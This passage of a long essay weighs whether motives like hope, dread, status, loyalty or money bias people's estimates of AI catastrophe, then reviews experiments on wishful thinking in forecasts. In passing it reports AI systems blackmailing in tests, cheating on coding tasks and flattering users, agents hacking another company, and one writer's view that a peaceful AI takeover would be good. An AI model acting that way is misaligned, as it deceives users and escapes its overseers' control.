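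He also had reasons that did not depend on his wishes. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it difficult to feel threatened by them. He imagined that human-level AI would work quite differently, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance. He also expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before any such danger arrived. These beliefs were common among AI researchers.

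When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two its command of language increasingly impressed him. OpenAI's later model, GPT-4, then showed clear progress in reasoning, although he suspected that the company had changed little apart from using more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

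In his October 2026 letter, Bengio judged his earlier self more harshly, writing that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one is probably the better guide to how much his wishes influenced his views. He wrote it within months of changing his mind, whereas by 2026 he was asking other people to examine their motives, and admitting his own bias helped him make that request. Even the earlier account leaves the size of the effect unclear. Someone with no attachment to the field who expected human-level AI in a hundred years might also have read Russell's book, agreed with it and felt no urgency.

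The timing of Bengio's change of mind helps a little in explaining it. The new evidence can explain why he changed his mind in the spring of 2023, but his wish to think well of AI research cannot, because that research was just as much his life's work in 2019. He may have been slower to take the danger seriously because of that wish, but he did come to do so.

Bengio's confession is direct evidence only about himself, and even he may misjudge how much a wish affected him years ago. He thinks human nature leads people to brush worrying thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. That is a reasonable guess, but his experience can't establish it for anyone else. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has just as much reason to want the field to be a force for good. But LeCun also has a technical reason for his low estimate of the risk, and we can't tell from Bengio's confession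 whether the motive or the technical reason matters more.

The same test is awkward for Bengio's later views. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic since he began working on his own technical solution. By October he was more confident than ever that the world was on a path to AI that people could control. A critic could say that he again believes what his work requires. But he may equally have learned from the research that his approach was promising, and the timing fits both explanations. In 2023 he had asked people on both sides, himself included, to watch for self-serving bias.

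### Avoiding dread

The thought of everyone dying, including one's own children, is so horrible that a person may drop it before examining whether it is realistic. Turing had this motive in mind, although the dread he described was mainly of machines surpassing humans. Bengio's statements show how strong the wish to avoid the thought can be. He told TIME that facing the risk was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He has a young grandchild, and he wrote in 2023 that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

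Bengio's statements are evidence that people want reassurance, but also that they can want it badly and still end up worried, as he did. Gowers's admission that he put off reading about extinction risk is a better example of avoidance, though what he feared was the duties that might follow if the arguments persuaded him.

Almost everyone dreads extinction, so dread alone can't explain why optimists and pessimists disagree. An accuser would have to show that optimists feel it more strongly or tolerate it less well. The charge also does poorly on the reversal test, because dread leads other people to exaggerate dangers.

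Someone who has avoided the arguments for AI risk should at least be unable to state the best ones. The accusation of wishful thinking therefore has some force against a person who dismisses the question, but very little against an optimist who can state the pessimists' case accurately.

### Human uniqueness and threatened professions

In 1948 Turing wrote that intellectual people had more to lose than others if machines could rival them. In a 1951 broadcast he added that they would oppose such machines out of fear for their jobs. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University, made a similar charge in a 2026 essay. Their own views on AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They argue that academics, writers and artists feel a strong need to condemn a technology that threatens their income and status, and so accept poor arguments against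 it. They cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

Most of their evidence concerns the quality of the arguments. One example is an apparent double standard about copying. Intellectuals used to defend remixes, fan fiction and Sci-Hub, a website that gives away academic papers without the publishers' permission, yet many now call it theft when companies train AI on published work. The essay's other main example is the environment. By its figures, a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American's yearly footprint is 14 tonnes. The essay adds that data centres had existed for decades, but concern about their environmental impact surged only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons.

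A change of standards is better evidence of bias than a bad argument, because people also make bad arguments about subjects they have no stake in. But the people who defended Sci-Hub may not be the people who now object to AI training, and someone can consistently treat a student who copies a paper more leniently than a huge company that copies millions. The timing of the environmental complaints is also ambiguous, since companies were planning many more data centres during the same period. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their account of motives does not refute any of the arguments, and that academics and artists may understand the institutions AI affects better than outsiders do.

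The motive does not reliably produce a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe either. A translator who fears for her job might insist that AI cannot really translate, which would make an AI takeover seem unlikely. But she might just as easily call AI a threat to humanity and demand a halt. The actors' union that endorsed the declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI came closer to this second response. Kumar and colleagues themselves consider mass death and human extinction dangers worth taking seriously.

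Denials that AI has a certain ability are at least easy to check. The translator can give a current system a difficult text and see how well it does. If she has not done so, inexperience may be enough to explain her mistake, without any motive. According to the essay, many critics have used only models that are several years old.

### Cures, wealth and longer life

Someone dying of a disease he expects AI to cure has about as large a stake in AI as a person can have. The blogger segyges reproduces a passage, attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Most people who ever lived are already dead, and the rest of us will die before long unless something changes. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development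 largely because he expects it to bring quicker medical progress, far greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of people alive today.

Barnett openly presents these benefits as a reason to accept some risk, which is different from underestimating the risk. An accuser will still say that people who want the benefits so much are bound to find the danger small. But suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and both think a twenty-year delay would reduce it to 3%. One favours the delay, and the other opposes it because people would die of curable diseases in the meantime. They disagree about what to do, but neither has let hope change their estimate of the risk.

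Hope is wishful thinking only when it lowers a person's estimate of the risk. If that happens often, people with the most to gain from early cures should give lower estimates than equally well-informed people with less to gain. A researcher could compare the old with the young, for example, although the two groups differ in other ways that might affect their answers. The fact that optimists look forward to cures doesn't show that hope lowered their estimates, since anyone who expected cures would look forward to them.

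### The founders of Mechanize

Barnett's own case combines evidence from incentives, timing and quality of argument. He, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left the research group Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which aims to enable the full automation of the economy. They could become very rich if the company succeeds. In 2025 Mechanize published an essay arguing that such automation is inevitable and that people should speed it up. Kulveit called the essay a good illustration of how intelligent people who are doing evil find "smart justifications why they are the heroes".

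Another participant in the discussion replied that the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit then cited a comment from about two years earlier in which Barnett described people handing more and more work and power to AI until they lost control. Barnett called this scenario "somewhat likely" and very bad, and suggested that people might use AI to foresee it and soften its effects. Kulveit objected that by 2025 the outcome was being presented as both inevitable and good, and that the idea of steering away from it had disappeared.

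Barnett answered that he had chosen his words poorly in the old comment. He said he had always objected mainly to AI seizing power by unlawful or violent means, and much less to people transferring power through law and trade. As evidence, he quoted another of his comments from 2023, in which he said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. In April 2024, about a year before Mechanize, he also used *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a discussion forum thread he began in 2020, to list ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most of his peers and less willing to support heavy regulation.

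These dates count against the claim that the company produced his optimism. A simpler explanation is that he already favoured automation and started a company to bring it about. The company may still have hardened his views, and his answer does not explain why the essay left out his earlier idea for steering the outcome. Barnett has also argued that if he were reasoning from self-interest, he could have kept quiet. That is a fair reply to an accusation of lying but a weaker one to an accusation of sincere bias, because people will give up a lot to keep thinking well of themselves.

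One participant inferred that the essay was written to excuse work its writers secretly thought was bad, because most of it argues that automation is inevitable and only the end argues that it is good. Another answered that one can tell almost nothing about writers' real views from the length of a passage. The second participant is right, since anyone replying to people who want to stop AI would spend time on whether it can be stopped. A third disputed the essay's argument. The essay uses nuclear weapons to show how hard it is to restrain a powerful technology, but he pointed out that the world has fewer of them than at the peak of the cold war and has avoided using them since.

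The founders' main case against the pessimists needs the same kind of answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length, so they can hardly be avoiding the subject. They object that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares list troubling behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery of users, as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things.

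Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that developers likewise can't predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine how a network behaves. They think this is more like a child learning from its surroundings. If a child grows up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict fairly reliably what the child will think about it.

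Yudkowsky and Soares also say that safety methods must work the first time an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle range first. They compare AI in that range to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argue that developers can find and correct problems during that period, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5.

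A critic can challenge all of these arguments without mentioning anyone's shares. Developers can adjust every number in a network and may still not control its goals, because they choose the adjustments by looking at how it behaves in training, and it may behave well there for the wrong reasons. A long middle range helps only if companies use it to fix what goes wrong. Benton points to a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The founders of Mechanize could treat the attack as an early problem that developers learn from, but Benton expects much worse if the companies keep up their pace and don't give safety a higher priority.

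## The case that people who see great risk believe what suits them

Hardly anyone who expects AI to kill everyone wants it to, so "wishful thinking" is usually the wrong term for what critics accuse the pessimists of. Critics have to identify something else that pessimists gain from the belief. They have suggested the comforts of religion, an outlet for private distress, a sense of importance, the company of friends who agree, and money.

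A person can enjoy these rewards whether or not the belief is true. A campaigner who feels important when he warns of extinction feels that way even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But he presumably dreads extinction too, which gives him a motive to find the arguments for it weak. For an AI executive, believing that AI is safe both relieves dread and protects her shares. Because the campaigner's motives conflict, his accuser has to show either that the reward is stronger than the dread or that the dread itself makes him exaggerate.

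### A substitute for religion

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a well-known version of the religious charge in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk posted on his website, Idle Words. He was criticizing Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that a machine able to improve itself could quickly surpass human intelligence and destroy humanity. Cegłowski first gave several reasons to doubt this. One was that great intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

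He then suggested a way to judge the idea without weighing the arguments. Suppose people in robes come to your door and give you arguments you can't refute that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take what he calls the inside view, you examine their arguments and end up convinced. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult.

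Cegłowski thinks that fear of superintelligence looks, from the outside, like a religion that committed atheists can accept. They don't have to believe in God at the outset, because they imagine building one. They expect the machine to be all-powerful and all-knowing, and either benevolent or a devil. He counts four ways it could make people immortal, including medical nanotechnology and copying brains into computers. He adds that the believers feel they must act at once, "and of course, they need money!"

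The promise of immortality is a poor explanation for pessimism, because someone who wanted that comfort should expect AI to help people. Sigal Samuel reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025) that Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5%. Believing that catastrophe is nearly certain offers little reassurance. It could still offer purpose and urgency, but those are different motives from the wish for immortality.

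The resemblance is also easy to find. An outline from the Social Science Research Council lists the stages of an apocalypse story, which include a time of suffering, a crisis that threatens humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. The rescue can be divine or scientific, and one example is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are real and astronomers can measure their paths, so a true warning about one could fit the outline as well as a false prophecy does.

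The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered Cegłowski in 2017. It pointed out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that only arguments and results show which one can do it. People who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost their money. MIRI also imagined the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody who says such a thing is right, so anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with the cranks.

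MIRI adds in its reply, as Yudkowsky had in his essay on authority, that whether someone looks like a crank matters much less once you have heard their arguments. Someone who can't follow the arguments still has good reason to consider how often people with similar predictions have been right, but it is hard to decide which predictions are similar. Cegłowski begins his talk with physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls that fear legitimate, though it was apocalyptic, and the physicists could settle it because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so it is hard to say whether the warnings are more like the physicists' question or the UFO claim.

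Counting failed prophecies has another weakness. Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, but nobody would be here to count one that came true. People would survive to count correct predictions of lesser disasters, so failed predictions of those are a fairer guide to how often alarmed people exaggerate.

Critics still make this charge. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk to string theory, because both are "completely inaccessible to experiment". Cegłowski had added "given our current technology" in 2016, and the technology has since changed. Researchers now test AI systems for blackmail and cheating, although they still can't test a superintelligence.

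### A faith on both sides

Several critics level the charge of religious thinking at more people than "doomers". Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks what he calls the religion of technological salvation in his book *More Everything Forever*. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. But another article, *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), begins its list of targets with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Marc Andreessen, all of whom build or finance technology.

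The philosopher Émile Torres sees the pessimists and the people who want to speed AI up as members of one futuristic faith who disagree about the outcome, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives an example. Yudkowsky thinks that an artificial general intelligence built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, and Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, but their disagreement depends on many shared assumptions.

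If Torres is right, the faith may help explain why both men think AI is so momentous. But since they share that faith, it cannot explain why one has a high p(doom) and the other a low one. The religious account therefore fails the reversal test as an explanation of pessimism. It is a stronger objection to their shared belief that AI will transform everything, which people such as Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

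Samuel avoids some of these problems by talking about worldviews. She compares reading the two sides to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never as both at once. She describes a worldview as a single story that combines basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence and values, and that can look more plausible than its parts. Her headline mentions only the pessimists, but in the article she also calls the "AI is normal technology" view a worldview. People can hold a worldview without getting anything from it, so saying that they have one is not a claim about their motives. She advises taking each story apart and looking for the faulty assumption.

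### Why *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is about evidence

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, also use religious language when they call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". By theology they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, immensely powerful beings, presented through parables and impossible to refute by observation. They distinguish this from merely sounding religious and from simply being wrong, as in the case of belief in a flat earth, which comes from misreading things that people can see. They complain that the book's main chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on real systems.

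The essay's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares have built an untestable theory would be just as strong if the two men had nothing to gain. The essay even says that it would be unfair to dismiss them as religious leaders without hearing their arguments. A reader who cites it as proof that pessimists need a faith is treating a criticism of evidence as a claim about motive. Even if the theory is untestable, simple error could explain why they built it.

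The criticism has some force. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour from a chatbot is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then claimed their theory had always allowed for it.

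But the cookie example leaves out training. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about how people usually behave. If his employer had rejected every earlier candidate who didn't seem generous, his cookies would be weaker evidence of what he is like. Today's chatbots may still be as friendly as they seem, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to discount appearances that doesn't apply to most colleagues.

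One reader of the essay objected that some arguments about risk have to rely on logic. If a researcher can describe a deceptive strategy that only a very capable system could carry out, its absence from weaker systems proves little. Another pointed out that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence might also cause a disaster. These replies show only that the danger is possible. Someone who gives it a probability above 95%, as Soares does, needs more evidence than a strategy that a future system might adopt. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They expect developers to keep correcting AI as they have so far, but evidence from present systems can't establish that this will work on a superintelligence.

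### Distress

Some people who treat pessimism as a symptom are drawing on their own experience. Valentine, who joined the community around the online forum LessWrong in 2011, wrote in late 2022 that his years of thinking about AI catastrophe had ended in a breakdown. He thought many others on the forum were caught in the same pattern. In his account, a person carries an old pain that has nothing to do with AI and cannot bear to feel it. Thinking about the end of the world lets the person attribute the pain to an outside cause and gives them something to work on. Like drinking, this brings relief without resolving the pain, so the person keeps doing it. Valentine said the arguments for danger might still be correct.

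He offered a way to recognise the problem. If your body is reacting to an emergency, but your survival does not depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing reality accurately. A reader gave the counterexample of someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. The danger is real even though no single minute matters. Another reader replied that a pounding heart would still not help the prisoner try the combinations. Both readers are right, so the fact that panic is useless is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

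Some other readers recognised themselves in the description, though one of them still thought that AI might kill everyone. Others said that it did not fit them at all and that they expected AI to wipe out humanity anyway. One of these said he would much rather build new things than prevent disasters. But Valentine had said that the need to have the AI question settled came from the addiction. If agreement counts as insight and disagreement as a symptom, no reply can count against the theory. Readers suggested better checks, such as listing a dozen signs of the pattern and counting how many people show them.

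In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine gave a more careful version that included a date. He guessed that many very intelligent people suffered trauma before they could speak, and that it affects how they see the world. In his account, when they meet and agree that everything is terrible, the frightened infant in each of them feels heard but not comforted, so it has to cry louder. A friend of his had compared the way people talk about the threat of AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever.

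Part of his evidence is that earlier generations also feared catastrophe. His parents remember warnings that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation. They reacted with the same weary recognition to the Mayan calendar and to Al Gore's warnings about climate change. But the scientific evidence for climate change is strong, and there was never any for a Mayan apocalypse. We can't use an explanation that covers both to work out which kind of warning the AI one is.

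Valentine proposed that the community stop and reconsider in January 2028 if things still felt much as they had in mid-2025. He expected people to find reasons to carry on as before if trauma was driving the alarm. He admitted that he could not define precisely what would count as feeling "basically like it does today", and that his theory might be hard to disprove. He also saw that people could explain a failed forecast by saying that the warning had prevented the disaster.

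The first reply raised a more serious problem with the date. Its writer said that most of the people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so few of them expected anything terrible by 2028. Suppose that after a quiet 2027, 95% of people driven by distress would still be alarmed, and so would 85% of people following the evidence. Finding someone still alarmed would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, in favour of distress. The figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever most pessimists already expected no catastrophe by that date. A better test would be to ask each person now what they expect to see by 2028 and how much they should change their mind if they are wrong. If people whose predictions turned out badly wrong didn't change their minds at all, that would give the theory some support.

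Even that would not show trauma, because pride or loyalty could have the same effect. Valentine had direct knowledge of his own distress and knew some of the people he was writing about, although he did not claim to have examined anyone. A stranger who calls Yudkowsky traumatised or mentally ill based on his books has much less evidence. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer a professional opinion on public figures whom they have not examined. A diagnosis made from a distance provides no clinical evidence, and even a correct one would not affect the argument about AI, since people with anxiety disorders are sometimes in real danger.

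### Status and the wish to matter

Belief in an AI catastrophe can make an ordinary programmer feel like one of the few people who understand the most important problem in history. Cegłowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines the happiness of all future minds as tears of joy that could refill the oceans every second for an almost unimaginable time. Cegłowski says this is a heavy burden to put on a twenty-year-old developer, and that it leads to "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world by being clever. He also says enthusiasts give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas, because these show the courage to follow an argument to the end. One of Valentine's readers noticed something similar among friends who seemed to compete over who was most worried, as if worry were a sign of intelligence.

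The accusation that people gain standing by being alarmed is promising because it can be tested. If it is true, they should give higher estimates of the risk in front of colleagues than they give anonymously. A researcher could ask the same people both ways. If their answers did not differ at all, that would count against the accusation. A difference would not show which answer was honest, though, since some people may also hide their fears from colleagues who find such fears ridiculous.

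In its reply, MIRI denies that outlandish claims are rewarded. It says Bostrom's careful work attracted more interest from researchers than the wilder ideas of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who believes he will never die. But Kurzweil is an optimist, so the comparison does not show whether extreme pessimists win more respect than moderate ones. In response to the charge of a hero complex, MIRI says that it doesn't matter who gets the credit, and that it hopes the work will feel like normal research within ten years. This is a good attitude for the institute to have, but an institute with a hero complex might also claim to have it.

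Earning respect within a small group can also lose a person respect elsewhere. In 2019, many AI researchers regarded talk of human-level AI arriving soon as hype, and the respectable position was that it would take a long time. Someone who wanted the whole field's approval had a reason to sound calm. The wish to matter also doesn't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio began to warn about AI, since they were already among the most honoured people in computing.

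The larger difficulty is that building a superintelligence makes a person feel at least as important as stopping one. Altman, who now runs OpenAI, is Cegłowski's favourite example of someone captivated by the idea of remaking the world. The wish to matter might well lead people to exaggerate how powerful AI will become. But that wish alone doesn't explain why one self-important person expects disaster and another expects a cure for every disease.

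### Loyalty and years already spent

Someone whose friends, job and reputation all depend on a belief has a lot to lose by giving it up. One of Valentine's readers recalled that thinking constantly about AI strategy had been a form of escape, that much of his sense of security around other people had come from being the sort of person who did it, and that he would have been frightened to stop. People also tend to continue with something because of what they have already put into it (the sunk cost effect), and Yudkowsky has put in about two decades.

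The history of Yudkowsky's argument gives some support to the charge that he believes what suits him. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his book with Soares, says that roughly the first two-thirds of the book tell a story that they and others worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, before modern chatbots. If the surprise of chatbots barely changed the main argument, the reason could be that they had already put so much work into it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say their theory is about superintelligence, and someone who sincerely thought so would have less reason to change it because of a chatbot.

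To separate the effect of sunk cost from that of prior knowledge, a researcher could show the same new result to veterans and newcomers who start with the same estimate of the risk. If sunk cost matters, veterans should revise their estimates less than newcomers when the result is reassuring, but not when it is alarming. If veterans revise less in both cases, the reason might be that they already know more.

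Pessimists' disagreements with one another also complicate the loyalty charge. According to Asterisk, many of the researchers who later took up AI safety accepted the basics of MIRI's view, but plenty did not. Loyalty might still protect the basics while allowing quarrels about the rest. It is a weaker explanation for the views of people who were never part of the group. In its 2017 reply, MIRI named ten researchers to show that the concern already looked respectable from the outside, among them Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Hinton at the University of Toronto. None of them needed the approval of an internet forum. But they may have picked up the idea from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so their agreement does not amount to ten independent discoveries, and several worked for companies with stakes of their own.

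Yudkowsky gave up a cherished belief when he stopped trying to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky still thinks superintelligence is desirable, because he sees no other way for humanity to settle other solar systems before the sun dies. Many pessimists were once similarly enthusiastic about technology, and their early hopes would have biased them towards optimism. A gloomy temperament or a dislike of machines is therefore less likely to explain why they first changed their minds. But that first change is little evidence of whether Yudkowsky could change his mind again after defending his new view for twenty years.

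### Money and the fear of falling behind

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that pressure for money and influence was making AI seem closer than it was. She called the result a scam. She had told a colleague about an AI organisation that expected human-level AI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up the technology. Her colleague admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

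Taylor described how such a distortion could work without a conspiracy. Projects that promise quick results attract more funding. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Fear of rivals also attracts funding. After Japan began a large AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more support from their government, as colleagues later said in private. Finally, researchers punish doubters. When Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, pointed out what the method could not do, several researchers replied that he had no solution of his own, which doesn't show that he was wrong.

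Taylor did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and readers objected that the word "scam" suggested they were. One reader also told Taylor that she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to play down their hopes, because more hype might cause another collapse. Taylor accepted that this pressure existed but thought the same analysis could include it along with the others. But nobody can tell whether the combined pressures favour short or long timelines without estimating how strong each one is.

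Readers also raised a problem with judging the debate by what people publish. Suppose a researcher believes that human-level AI is close because two existing techniques would work well together. If she fears that publishing the idea would bring it closer, she will keep it to herself, and sceptics will be unable to tell her from someone who has no reason for the same prediction. Outsiders should not accept a claim because of secret evidence, but the secrecy does not show that the claim is false.

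Taylor's argument is about timelines, and later progress has given both sides much more evidence about them. It doesn't explain a high p(doom), since investors who want quick results generally want safe ones. She also wrote that if she had found the technical case for short timelines convincing, she would have written a very different essay or none. Lewis would have approved of her judging the technical case before discussing motives, though she left most of the technical discussion to Marcus.

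The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a more direct accusation. According to Religion News Service, they think some people who sign public warnings about AI are sincere, while others are running a con. They think that Musk and Altman use the danger to advertise their companies, and that Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, uses it to raise money for his research centre. They sum this up as "scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". That hardly describes MIRI, whose best-known members want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence. But MIRI depends on donations, and people who thought the danger was small would have little reason to give.

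Critics make the same point more personally when they say that MIRI's staff owe their salaries to alarm about AI. American charities must publish the pay of their leaders and best-paid employees in an annual tax return, Form 990, but the return cannot show whether the money influenced anyone's beliefs. A large salary would give someone a strong reason to keep a belief, but a small one would not rule out bias, because people also want to keep modestly paid jobs. The figures need to be compared with what the same people could earn elsewhere. Samuel writes that some of Yudkowsky's followers took jobs at the major AI companies in the hope of making them safer, so people who share his fears can still earn the industry's salaries.

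As with the founders of Mechanize, the order of events matters more than the amount of money. Donations that rise after a frightening book would show that fear leads people to give. To show that money influences the staff's estimates of the risk, an accuser would need to find people whose estimates rose after their pay came to depend on alarm, or fell after it no longer did, while the estimates of similar people with no such stake did not change.

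## How far wishes and interests bend judgement in general

Nearly everyone in the dispute over AI has some motive for believing what they believe. An accuser can't draw conclusions from this without knowing how much motives usually change people's judgement. Psychologists have found good evidence that wishes affect how people treat arguments, but much weaker evidence that they affect the probabilities people give.

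Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. The first motive leads people to reason in the way they think most suitable, and the second in the way most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Kunda thought there was considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. For example, people who do badly on a test rate it as less valid, and people find a research claim less convincing when it implies something bad about their own future.

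Nobody is likely to prove these people wrong, but a forecaster usually knows that events may contradict her. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, suggested that people therefore bend their forecasts less than their other opinions, and reviewed the experiments on wishful thinking in forecasts.

### Experiments on wanting an outcome

People often expect the outcome they want, but not necessarily because they want it. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. A voter who has heard good things about a candidate may like him and expect him to win for the same reason, and some people come to support whoever seems likely to win. To isolate the effect of a wish, researchers have to create one, for instance by paying some people if an event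 happens and others if it doesn't. Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control.

In 1951 the psychologist Marks told children what share of the cards in each pack had pictures, then had them draw from it. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost a point in others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. The effect was much smaller with undergraduates. Across all the packs, 61% of them expected to draw a picture card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

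These participants had to say which card they would draw. Krizan and Windschitl's averages show that the effect almost disappeared when other researchers asked for a probability instead.

| What participants gave | Setting | Participants | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of what would happen | Games of chance | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
| A probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
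| A probability | More realistic events, mostly contests | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if half the participants predict an outcome when they don't want it, about 69% predict it when they do. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the typical person who wants the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 58% of the people who don't.

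Wishes may have a larger effect on predictions than on probability estimates partly because people use them to break ties. If half the cards in a pack are marked, anyone can see that the chance of drawing a marked card is 50%, so wishes have little influence on that estimate. But someone who has to predict which kind of card will be drawn has no good reason to choose either, so she may as well choose the one she wants. A p(doom) is a probability, so the smaller effects are the better guide to it, although nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from a known proportion, as they can with the cards.

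The more realistic experiments gave mixed results. In two of them, a researcher divided people into arbitrary teams for a dart-throwing contest, and each team rated its own chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than its opponents did. Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment used a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. Participants overestimated the teammate's chances on easy subjects, such as fast food chains, and underestimated them on hard ones, such as baroque music, but overall they did not favour the teammate.

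### How a wish affects a forecast

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, found little evidence of the bias in seven experiments. People thought they were no more likely to draw a bead of a certain colour from a jar when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. If anything, they thought the winning bead less likely. In stories about two rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child, making one rival more appealing did not lead participants to think that person more likely to win. There was a slight effect when participants would win a prize if one rival succeeded. In the last experiment, some participants would win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others if it did not. The two groups thought such a move about equally likely, though a reward for accuracy may have hidden an effect.

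Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish can influence which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people assign once they are considering a given body of evidence. An experiment by Klein, which Krizan and Windschitl describe, fits this idea. Participants would win $15 if a certain contestant came out ahead in estimating numbers of dots. The prize had no effect on their forecasts until they saw the result of the first round and so had some evidence to consider.

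Even an apparent effect of desire may have another cause. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match, and these people rated the team's chances more highly. But the researchers got a similar result by merely drawing attention to a team, so the money may have raised the ratings by making people think more about the team.

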